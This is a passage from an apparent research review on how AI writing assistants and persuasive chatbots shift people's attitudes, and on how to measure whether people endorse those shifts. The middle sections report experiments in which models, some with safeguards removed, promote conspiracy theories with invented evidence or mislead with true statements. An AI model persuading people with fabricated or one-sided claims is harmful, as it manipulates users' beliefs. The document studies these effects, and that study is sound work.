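The last arm, which disables the tab key for a randomly chosen group, would directly test whether seeing the suggestions is enough to shift attitudes. In the first experiment, roughly 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted as well. This suggests that seeing the suggestions is enough, but these people selected themselves, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone is not a randomized comparison. If they resembled the participants in the 2023 study, they probably disagreed with the assistant more than average to begin with, in which case the comparison understates how far they moved. They could also differ in ways that exaggerate the shift.

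A suggestion could plausibly have an effect even when the writer rejects it, by raising a topic that the writer then addresses. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their own sessions with a slanted assistant. One said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without it. Others wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, and so still wrote about topics the assistant had raised. The researchers also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had logged. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed themselves.

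These ratios partly reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, because someone already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. However, the comparison between randomly assigned arms avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, since people with the critical assistant gave more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

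In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative side depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants moved from the answers they had given weeks earlier towards the assistant's position, while the comparison group did not. The effect therefore extends beyond social media and school tests to at least one issue on which many Americans have long-standing opinions.

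### Warnings before, debriefing after

The researchers also told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others right after. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

If people appear to keep a shift after learning about the bias, a withdrawn share close to zero is not enough to show that they endorse the shift. One reason is that the study may have missed a moderate reduction. Suppose that each arm had about 275 people and that answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference between debriefed and other users of the assistant would extend about 0.2 points either way, so the study could easily miss a debriefing effect that removed a third of a half-point shift. Adjusting for people's baseline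 answers would narrow the interval by an amount that depends on how closely those answers predict their later ones.

The result shows that a short notice about bias is a poor safeguard, but it is much weaker evidence that properly informed people would want to keep their new attitudes. Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Joan would learn from such a notice that the assistant was unreliable, but not which of her current reasons came from it. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced them, and someone who believes that sees no influence to undo.

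### How writing might change the writer's mind

Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism behind the attitude shifts, but she named three possible ones. These lead to different predictions about whether people would endorse their new attitudes.

According to cognitive dissonance theory, a person who freely says something she doesn't believe feels uncomfortable, and she can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe it. If Joan opposed the charge but softened her opposition after posting a paragraph in favour, this could be why. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people with no firm opinion work out what they think from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Joan reads her post, sees that it favours the charge, and concludes that she must favour it. Biased scanning is a third, more ordinary possible explanation.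 Writing with the assistant brings one side's reasons to mind, and those reasons are still the easiest to recall when people give their opinions in the survey.

Researchers can separate biased scanning from dissonance and self-perception by varying how free people feel. They could randomly assign people either to a group that can accept or reject the software's suggestions or to one that must include them. Dissonance and self-perception should be weaker in the second group, because people who had no choice can blame the software for what they wrote. Biased scanning should work about equally well in both groups, because both process the same arguments. Researchers can then use the earlier baselines to tell dissonance from self-perception. Dissonance should mainly affect opponents of the charge, because it requires a conflict between the text and an existing view, while self-perception should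 mainly affect people who had no settled view.

The best evidence on the role of choice comes from research that didn't involve AI. Vaidis and colleagues coordinated 39 laboratories in 19 countries, which recruited 4,898 students. Most of the laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees, which few of them wanted. Experimenters reminded some students that taking part was voluntary and told others to begin. Students who got the reminder felt much freer to decline (6.5 against 4.4 on a 9-point scale), but the two groups' attitudes afterwards were almost identical, with a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Students who argued for the unwelcome policy still ended up with different attitudes from students who wrote a neutral essay.

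So writing one side's arguments seems to move people even when they have a good excuse for doing it. This counts against the dissonance explanation, is harder to explain by self-perception, and fits biased scanning fairly well. But it doesn't settle which explanation applies to writing assistants. The students knew which side they were arguing and had to think up the arguments themselves, and even those without the reminder felt somewhat free. Joan believed throughout that she was giving her own opinion, which is when self-perception should be strongest.

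If dissonance caused Joan's shift, she changed her mind to feel better about a post that she might not have written without the assistant. Once she learns this, she has little reason to keep the new attitude. The result is similar if self-perception caused the shift, because her inference about her attitude was partly mistaken, since the operator had chosen what she would see. However, she did accept some sentences and reject others, which is real evidence about what she thinks.

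Biased scanning leaves a participant better able to defend her new view, because she has reasons for it, and they may be good ones. A debriefing about the assistant's instructions might therefore not sway her at all. But the assistant selected those reasons from one side, and she might change her mind again after considering the other. This is a strong argument for testing whether she endorses the shift both after a debriefing and after balanced reflection.

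Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed seemed to approve of the assistant's influence. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions, and said while watching the replay that they were about real issues. The other noticed having moved away from a neutral position and was "fine with it". Both answered before the researchers revealed the slant, so their answers show only that they approved when asked, without having been told about it.

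The mechanisms may also differ in how long their effects last. Reasons that happened to be on someone's mind should lose their influence as she forgets them, while someone who has concluded that she supports the charge may go on believing it. The experiments can't test this because neither team measured attitudes again weeks later. Jakesch and colleagues were guessing when they called the shift "likely transient" in discussing the ethics of their study.

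### Assistants that nobody has slanted

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their writing assistant a strong slant to find out how it could affect people's opinions. Most real assistants have no operator pushing one side of a question, but they still change what people write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote political paragraphs themselves and then edited versions that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had produced from their input. They changed the AI's version only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. Readers who didn't know which version was which rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

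Most writers said they did not want AI to make their political stance look more extreme. Röttger and colleagues then recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a notice that AI tends to do this. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. People can apparently approve of a particular paragraph while objecting to how the assistant changes paragraphs in general. But the study measured how readers saw the writers, and did not show that the writers' own attitudes changed.

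Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Among people who used it extensively, nearly 70 percent more essays stayed neutral on the question. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some heavy users may have had less to say. This study, too, measured the positions taken in the essays, not changes in participants' attitudes to money.

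Researchers who want a balanced assistant for their comparison arm therefore can't assume that an ordinary one is neutral. They need to have raters label its suggestions, as Jakesch and colleagues did for the slanted ones. These experiments are also hard to extrapolate to everyday use. An ordinary assistant will usually have a weaker slant than the experimental ones, but people use it every day, and one session of a few minutes can't show whether small shifts accumulate or cancel out.

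## Exposing people to a persuasive chatbot

A chatbot can also change people's minds by arguing with them openly, as it did with Tom. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced the design that his conversation follows. Researchers who use it don't need to hide the arguments, but they must track what a chatbot says in hundreds or thousands of different conversations.

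### From a stated belief to a second rating

The researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned 60 percent of them to discuss the theory with the model, which received their reasons, their rating and an instruction to talk them out of the theory. The other 40 percent talked with the model about the American medical system, dogs versus cats, or firefighters. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average, they rated their sentence again.

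Because the model responds to each person's own reasons, Tom can bring up the flag that seems to wave in the photographs and get an answer about it. But this also means that no two participants receive the same exposure. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect of the conversations, but not which argument caused it. The personal sentences also make individual ratings hard to compare, since an 80 for a faked moon landing may mean something different from an 80 for a stolen election. This matters less when comparing the arms, because random assignment spreads the theories about evenly across them.

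The design is easy to adapt to attitudes. Joan could write down why she is torn about the congestion charge, rate her support for it, discuss it with a chatbot and then rate her support again.

Researchers have to check the model's summaries. In the first experiment, the original analysis left out 55 people whose theories the model had summarized inaccurately, along with people who didn't name an actual conspiracy theory or rated theirs below 50. Such exclusions preserve the randomization as long as they depend only on answers given before the conversation.

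An experiment that keeps only believers needs a comparison arm, because some people give an unusually high answer on a particular day and on average will answer lower the next time, whatever happens in between. In the original results, this drift was small. Belief in the comparison arm, which discussed an unrelated topic, fell by about 1 percent in the first experiment and 3 percent in the second, while belief in the debunking arm fell by 21 and 19 percent.

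Comparison with a control group that chats with an AI about an unrelated topic removes the effects of answering the same question twice and of chatting with an AI at all. It doesn't show whether a person making the same case would have been as persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments that tested this by assigning some participants to human persuaders, others to AI persuaders, and a control group to an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

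### The 2024 results and their correction

The debunking conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 percent. In the original paper, the difference from the comparison arm was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. More than a quarter of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up with a belief rating below 50, compared with 2.4 percent of those who talked about something else.

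The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original belief, a difference of 12.7 points remained.

The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 widespread conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Their average belief fell by about 3 points in the debunking arm and rose by 1.6 points in the comparison arm, and at two months the debunking arm was still 2.5 points below where it had started. Tom might come away slightly more doubtful about other supposed cover-ups. Researchers who test whether he endorses the shift need to ask about those other beliefs too, because he might be glad to have changed his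 mind about the moon landings but surprised to learn that his other beliefs had also changed.

In June 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the manuscript described, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers posted corrected files in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After the correction, 748 people passed the screening in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The primary analyses now include 2,044 people who gave ratings before and after the conversation, down from the 2,190 believers in the original paper.

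The correction also uses a simpler type of standard error than the manuscript described, and it analyses intentions to join protests in only one of the second experiment's two survey waves. The main findings did not change: a reduction of about 20 percent, an effect that remained at two months, and spillover to unrelated theories. The figures in points above come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

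Other researchers have obtained similar results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, applied the method to beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested it on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that such conversations can work while a theory is still emerging. Accuracy is harder to judge then, because investigators may not yet have established what happened.

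The best current summary is the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review of randomized trials by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (November 2026). *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites its average for AI conversations about conspiracy theories, a reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. This is well below the 1.15 and 0.79 that the 2024 paper reported for its two experiments. Some of the gap could come from measuring effects in standard deviations. If a study admits only people with similar starting beliefs, its standard deviation is smaller, so the same change in points gives a larger effect.

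### Facts and claims that look like facts

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested what makes these conversations work by assigning 1,297 people to eight versions of the debunking dialogue, each varying some feature of how people interacted with GPT-4. The effect held up under most of the changes, and the researchers have since cited the study to support the view that these models persuade by providing a lot of relevant evidence.

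Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about politics on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 76,977 people talk with 19 models about 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a better instruction made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. These methods increased persuasiveness more than tailoring the arguments to the individual or using a larger model did. They worked by getting models to produce more information, and when they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

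Costello and colleagues had a professional fact-checker examine 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the 2024 experiments, and 127 were true and one was misleading. A researcher might rewrite the instruction to make the chatbot more persuasive, because a bigger shift is easier to detect and to divide into kept and withdrawn parts. But the rewritten chatbot may also make more false claims. If participants later reject the shift, the researcher won't know whether they object to having been persuaded by an AI or to having been misinformed. The remedy is to save every conversation and check the claims in each arm.

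The importance of facts in persuasion doesn't by itself show that people would endorse the resulting attitude shifts. Participants usually can't check a chatbot's claims during the conversation, and an invented statistic looks much like a real one. A participant persuaded by a fact can still remember it, repeat it and check it later, while one who merely liked the chatbot's tone has little to check.

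### The same conversation in both directions

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue either for or against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about. The researchers admitted only those who rated it between 25 and 75, which left room for belief to rise or fall and avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways. Each conversation opened with the participant's description of the theory, and people typically sent four or five messages. A separate check classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

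The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Promoting a theory raised belief by 13.6 points (95 percent interval 12.2 to 15.1), and debunking lowered it by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1). The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

These figures are changes from before to after, because the experiment had no control arm in which the chatbot discussed an unrelated topic. The researchers reasonably left it out because earlier studies had found almost no change in such arms, but its absence makes the comparison between promoting and debunking less secure than the random assignment suggests. If everyone's belief would have drifted down by two points anyway, promotion would have raised belief by 15.6 points and debunking would have lowered it by only 10.1, so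 promotion would have had a clearly larger effect instead of the roughly equal one it appears to have. The total distance between the arms, 25.7 points, would be the same either way. Researchers who want to know how far each chatbot moved people need the third arm.

Debunking shifted 16 percent of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for promotion, a difference the averages don't show. Promotion more often made people a little more willing to think the theory had some truth to it.

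People rated the promoting AI more favourably. The size of each gap depends on the scale, so the table gives both.

| What participants rated in the first experiment | Promoting AI | Debunking AI |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial or collaborative (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Rise in trust in AI (on a 1 to 7 scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

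Participants considered the debunking and promoting AIs about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to challenge them while the promoting AI could agree. The second experiment, with GPT-4o's normal safeguards, produced the same pattern for information, arguments and collaboration. But the paper reports that overall ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for the debunking AI across all four experiments, in conversations where the model followed its instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which says participants rated the promoting AI as more informative and collaborative.

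Researchers cannot use the pooled ratings to tell good influence from bad, whichever way the ratings point. In the first experiment, a researcher who looked only at the size of the shift and people's satisfaction would have judged the AI that spread mostly false theories to be at least as good as the one that corrected them. Trust is no better a guide, because people who trusted AI more before the conversation moved further in whichever direction the model pushed them.

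The safeguards that companies build into their models did not reliably prevent this. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking it. The fourth experiment used four then-leading models, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it in 62.5 percent of those conversations, so belief fell by 14 points in its promotion arm.

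GPT-5.2's behaviour is reassuring, but it would ruin an experiment if the researchers did not read the conversations, because they would label people as exposed to one side when most had heard the other. Refusals can depend on what the participant writes, so discarding conversations with refusals would undo the randomization, much as dropping people who ignore a writing assistant would. The main analysis should keep these conversations and report how often the model complied with its instructions.

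In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, which had raised belief by more than 20 points, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant.

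People may not have fully stood behind a belief they had only just acquired, or they may have stood behind it but worried about looking foolish. Costello and colleagues think people may also be more careful about sharing content that could be false. A question about posting in public is therefore useful to add to the questionnaire, but it does not measure endorsement on its own.

### Misleading people with true statements

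In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6 points. The share of the promoting AI's claims that were false fell from 22.8 percent in the second experiment to 5.9 percent. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately and treat its results as exploratory.

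Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, often because it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64 percent as effective as the unconstrained model.

A chatbot can mislead people by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could tell Tom, accurately, that the CIA ran secret experiments on people in a programme called MK Ultra. That might well make a faked moon landing seem more plausible to him, though it is no evidence of one. In the first two experiments, promotion raised belief by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

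A chatbot can also use false claims to move people toward a true conclusion. When the model without safeguards debunked theories, 11.8 percent of its claims were false. Someone persuaded by one of these false claims ended up closer to the truth, but might want to reconsider after learning that the claim was invented. Checking only whether participants reached the right conclusion would miss this, so researchers have to score the chatbot's claims separately from its conclusion.

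### What the corrective debriefing removed

Everyone in the promotion arms received a corrective debriefing, which tells participants about the influence and argues against it. They read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims from the first conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points from its post-promotion level, ending 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it started.

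This is a very good result for the participants' welfare, since the researchers had just misled them, but it is harder to interpret as a test of endorsement. Promotion had raised belief by 13.6 points, and the debriefing lowered it by 19.2, or 141 percent of the original shift. The debriefing must have done more than undo the AI's influence, because it was itself a debunking conversation, which could have lowered belief even in people who had never talked to the promoting AI.

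Some of the promoted belief may have survived the corrective conversation, even though people ended below their starting point. People who went straight into a debunking conversation ended 12.1 points below their starting point, while those who were corrected after the promotion ended 5.8 points below theirs. If the two conversations were about equally persuasive, perhaps 6 points of the promoted belief survived. This estimate is rough because the correcting model had different instructions and its safeguards in place. An additional arm in which people chat about an unrelated topic before the same corrective conversation could settle the question. A debriefing that only disclosed the chatbot's instructions would test endorsement more directly.

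In the fourth experiment, people in the debunking arm also had the corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower afterwards. This is the closest these studies come to evidence that people keep shifts towards the truth and give up shifts away from it. But the correcting model was not neutral. Most of the theories were false, so an honest correction would tend to undermine the promoting AI and support the debunking one, which means both conversations in the debunking arm tended to favour the same conclusion.

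### Whether good evidence is enough for endorsement

One simpler rule would be to count a shift as endorsed whenever true and relevant evidence produced it. This would include Tom's shift but exclude one produced by fabricated evidence, and researchers would not have to ask participants what they think of being persuaded. The rule has strong appeal because a sound argument stays sound whatever the chatbot's instructions were.

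But Tom might still go back to 80 because he thinks the chatbot was part of the cover-up. A defender of the rule could answer that he would keep the shift if he were thinking clearly. That may be true, but it concerns what Tom ought to believe, which belongs under accuracy, rather than what he would stand by.

It is also difficult to show that the evidence caused the shift. The chatbot may have told Tom about the reflectors on the moon but persuaded him by being patient, or by writing more than he had the energy to dispute. The models in the fourth experiment wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120. *Just the facts* and Hackenburg and colleagues support the view that information accounts for much of the persuasion on average, but they can't show that it persuaded any particular person.

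Evidence can also be true and relevant but one-sided. Even if everything a chatbot told Joan in favour of the congestion charge was accurate, she might go back to 50 after hearing what the charge would cost night-shift workers who have no bus. A stricter rule could require the chatbot to leave out nothing important, but people disagree about what is important in a policy, and that is often why they disagree about the policy itself.

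So good evidence makes endorsement more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and an experiment could measure the size of the effect. Researchers might give two groups a chatbot that argues for the charge using only accurate claims, and instruct one of the chatbots to include the best evidence against it as well. A third group would talk about travel. Afterwards, everyone would learn how the researchers had instructed the chatbots, read the same balanced summary of the evidence and rate the charge again. Suppose that, relative to the travel group, the one-sided chatbot first raised support by 8 points and the two-sided one by 5, and that 3 and 4 points remained at the end. The one-sided chatbot would have had the larger effect at first but the smaller one after people learned about its instructions and read the summary.

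## Measuring attitudes and awareness of influence

After participants use the assistant or the chatbot, researchers ask what they think of the congestion charge. The researchers are looking for a shift of only about six points, so an error of two or three points matters. Errors arise when participants click carelessly, try to look consistent or please the researcher, or hide an embarrassing view. It is even harder to find out whether participants noticed the AI's influence.

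### How many questions, and when

The simplest measure is a single rating, but Joan might click 60 today and 52 tomorrow without having changed her mind. Averaging several questions about the charge cancels some of this noise. If noise accounts for half of the variance in answers to a single question and is independent from one question to the next, averaging four questions lowers the standard deviation from 25 points to about 20. A study with 500 people then becomes as precise as a single-question study with 800. Some questions should be worded in favour of the charge and others against it, because some people agree with almost any statement. However, an average can hide a narrow effect. If the AI convinced people that the charge would pay for buses and changed nothing else, only one of the four answers would change, so researchers should also report the results for each question.

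Adjusting for people's baseline answers also makes the estimate more precise. If those answers correlate at r with later ones, the adjustment multiplies the width of the confidence interval by √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, the interval shrinks to 60 percent of its former width. A baseline from a month earlier might correlate at only 0.6, which would shrink the interval only to 80 percent.

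A baseline taken minutes before the exposure is more precise, but it is also more likely to make people feel committed to their first answer. In 2021, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this worry and recommended measuring before and after whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers. A large study could randomly assign the timing of the baseline and test whether the measured attitude shift differs.

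### Distractor questions and demand effects

Distractor questions on other subjects make it harder for participants to guess which answer the researchers care about. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) repeated only six of their twelve political statements in the second questionnaire and added six new ones. They told participants that some statements might reappear because the software drew them all from one pool. Distractors can also reveal an unexpected effect of the exposure. If an AI argues for a congestion charge and support for school uniforms, an unrelated policy, also rises, people in the exposure arm may simply have become more agreeable.

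Distractors mainly guard against demand effects, which bias the attitude shift only if they differ between the arms. If everyone adds two points to please the researchers, the gap between the arms is still six points. But demand effects can differ, because someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for the charge can guess the study's purpose more easily than someone who chatted about travel.

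Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much it matters if participants guess what researchers expect to find. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told randomly chosen participants the hypothesis. On average, the experiments' effects did not detectably differ between people who knew the hypothesis and people who didn't. This held even when the researchers offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis, although the money did make a difference in some of the experiments.

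One reason may be that people weren't reading. When told nothing about the hypothesis, a third of participants picked the right one from a list of six or seven. Stating it outright raised that share by only 14 and 19 percentage points in two of the experiments. In a blog discussion, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a researcher named Sood attributes the missing demand effects to inattention. If he is right, the result is less reassuring for AI experiments, because participants who have to write a post or argue their side are probably more alert.

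Researchers who are still worried can measure how far demand could push the answers. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this for eleven standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected people to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The answer people would give without a demand effect should lie between the two groups' answers. This assumes that people on average comply with the researcher's wishes instead of defying them, and that any hints in the ordinary study are weaker than the explicit statement.

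The two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When de Quidt and colleagues instead told people that they would be doing the researchers a favour, the average difference rose to 0.6 standard deviations. They consider the smaller difference modest, and for most purposes it is, but on the congestion-charge scale it equals about three points, or half of the shift.

The same method puts limits on the shift. Suppose the exposure arm averages 61 when told to expect more support and 59 when told to expect less, while the comparison arm averages 55 and 53. The smallest shift consistent with these answers is 59 − 55 = 4 points, and the largest is 61 − 53 = 8. Demand could then explain at most two of the original six points. The method needs a large sample, because even with 200 people in each of the four groups, chance could move each limit by about five points in either direction.

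The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough and that bounding works well when doubts remain. That seems right for the first attitude measurement. Doubts are stronger after a debriefing, because people who have just learned that the AI was slanted can easily guess that the researchers hope they will correct themselves. If the budget allows for bounding only one measurement, it should be the one taken after the debriefing.

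### Private answers and list experiments

People may also change their answers to look good, whatever the researcher hopes to find. Tom might be embarrassed to admit that he still doubts the moon landings after a chatbot has answered all his objections. Letting people answer alone on a screen, without giving their names, prevents some of this. A list experiment offers more privacy because not even the researcher learns what a particular person thinks. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes it among the common designs for measuring sensitive attitudes.

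For the congestion charge, half of the participants could see three harmless statements, such as "I have a pet", "I have been to Scotland" and "I play an instrument", and report only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same three statements plus "I support the congestion charge". If the short list averages 1.40 true statements and the long list 1.96, the difference of 0.56 means that 56 percent support the charge. In the exposure arm, the long list might average 2.05, which gives 65 percent. A participant who reports that all four statements are true still reveals that she supports the charge, so the harmless statements should rarely all apply to one person.

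This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add variation unrelated to the charge. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each arm has 400 people, half of them on each list, the 95 percent interval for the nine-point difference between arms would extend about 28 percentage points either way. With a direct yes-or-no question, it would extend about 7. The list experiment would need 16 times as many people to match that precision, or 12,800 instead of 800.

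Researchers who only want the difference between the arms can get a narrower interval by giving everyone the long list. As long as the AI doesn't change how people answer the harmless statements, any difference in average counts comes from the statement about the charge. The interval extends about 14 points either way, and matching the direct question's precision takes four times as many people. Even so, the method makes sense only when people have a strong reason to hide their view, and they seldom do with a congestion charge. It also can't help with influence that people haven't noticed, since it only helps them disclose what they already know about themselves.

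### Choices with real stakes

Researchers sometimes offer participants a choice with consequences, because a rating commits them to nothing. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models argue for one of eight British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Their 14,779 participants could then sign the real petition with their name and email address. Compared with an AI conversation on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, they also led participants to give 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

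An AI's effect on attitudes did not reliably predict its effect on petition signing. Across the 15 versions of the persuasive AI in the first study, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Instructing the model to give information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Instructing it to combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

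Fifteen and eight are small numbers for estimating a correlation. The approximate 95 percent intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a moderate or even fairly strong relationship is still possible. The strategies also had rather similar effects on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. And because the correlations compare versions of the AI, they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. An exploratory analysis suggests why the effects on attitudes and signing might be unrelated. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already had.

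A signature is therefore not a more accurate measure of attitude than the rating, because a long-standing supporter can sign without having changed her mind, and someone who has been persuaded may never sign. Researchers who study attitude shifts should keep the attitude question as their main outcome and treat actions as a second outcome, with its own test of endorsement. For example, they could tell people what the AI was instructed to do and then let them withdraw their signatures. A study that measured only attitudes could miss the influence of a chatbot that doesn't change opinions but gets people to do things they would rather not have done.

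### Remembering what one used to think

Researchers without a baseline might ask participants afterwards what they used to think. The classic argument against this is a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). High school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of driving children to other schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, they discussed busing in groups of three who agreed on the issue. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, presented prepared arguments for the other side.

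Opponents of busing softened considerably, and most of its supporters turned against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and reminded them that they would check. A control group recalled its answers accurately, but the students who had been in the discussions remembered holding views much like their new ones. On average, the former supporters remembered opposing busing, and they remembered stronger opposition than the former opponents did. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

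"Did the AI change your mind?" is an even harder question, because people must remember their old attitude and also work out what caused the new one. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which causes are plausible, not by observing their own thinking. They describe a 1931 experiment by Maier in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and people typically thought of turning it into a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help people solve the problem. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had played no part.

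People can therefore miss a real influence and report an imaginary one. Joan will probably deny that the assistant moved her, as most participants in the co-writing experiments did, because accepting a few words of grey text doesn't seem like enough to change someone's mind. Someone who has had a long argument with a chatbot may credit it with a view he would have held anyway. If researchers ask participants at all whether the AI changed their minds, they should ask the comparison arm too. If 20 percent of the exposure arm say that it changed their mind about the charge, and 15 percent of the people who only talked to it about travel say the same, most of the yeses are mistaken.

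### Defending answers one never gave

Asking "You rated the charge at 60. Do you stand by that?" may also be a poor test of endorsement. Research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that what they got is not what they chose, suggests that many would say yes even if they had given a different number.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, such as that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale. A slip of paper bearing some of the statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing opposite statements beside the same ratings. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69 percent accepted at least one of two reversals, and they often argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. People with strong opinions were more likely to notice,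 but nearly a third of the reversals went undetected even when the original rating was at an end of the scale.

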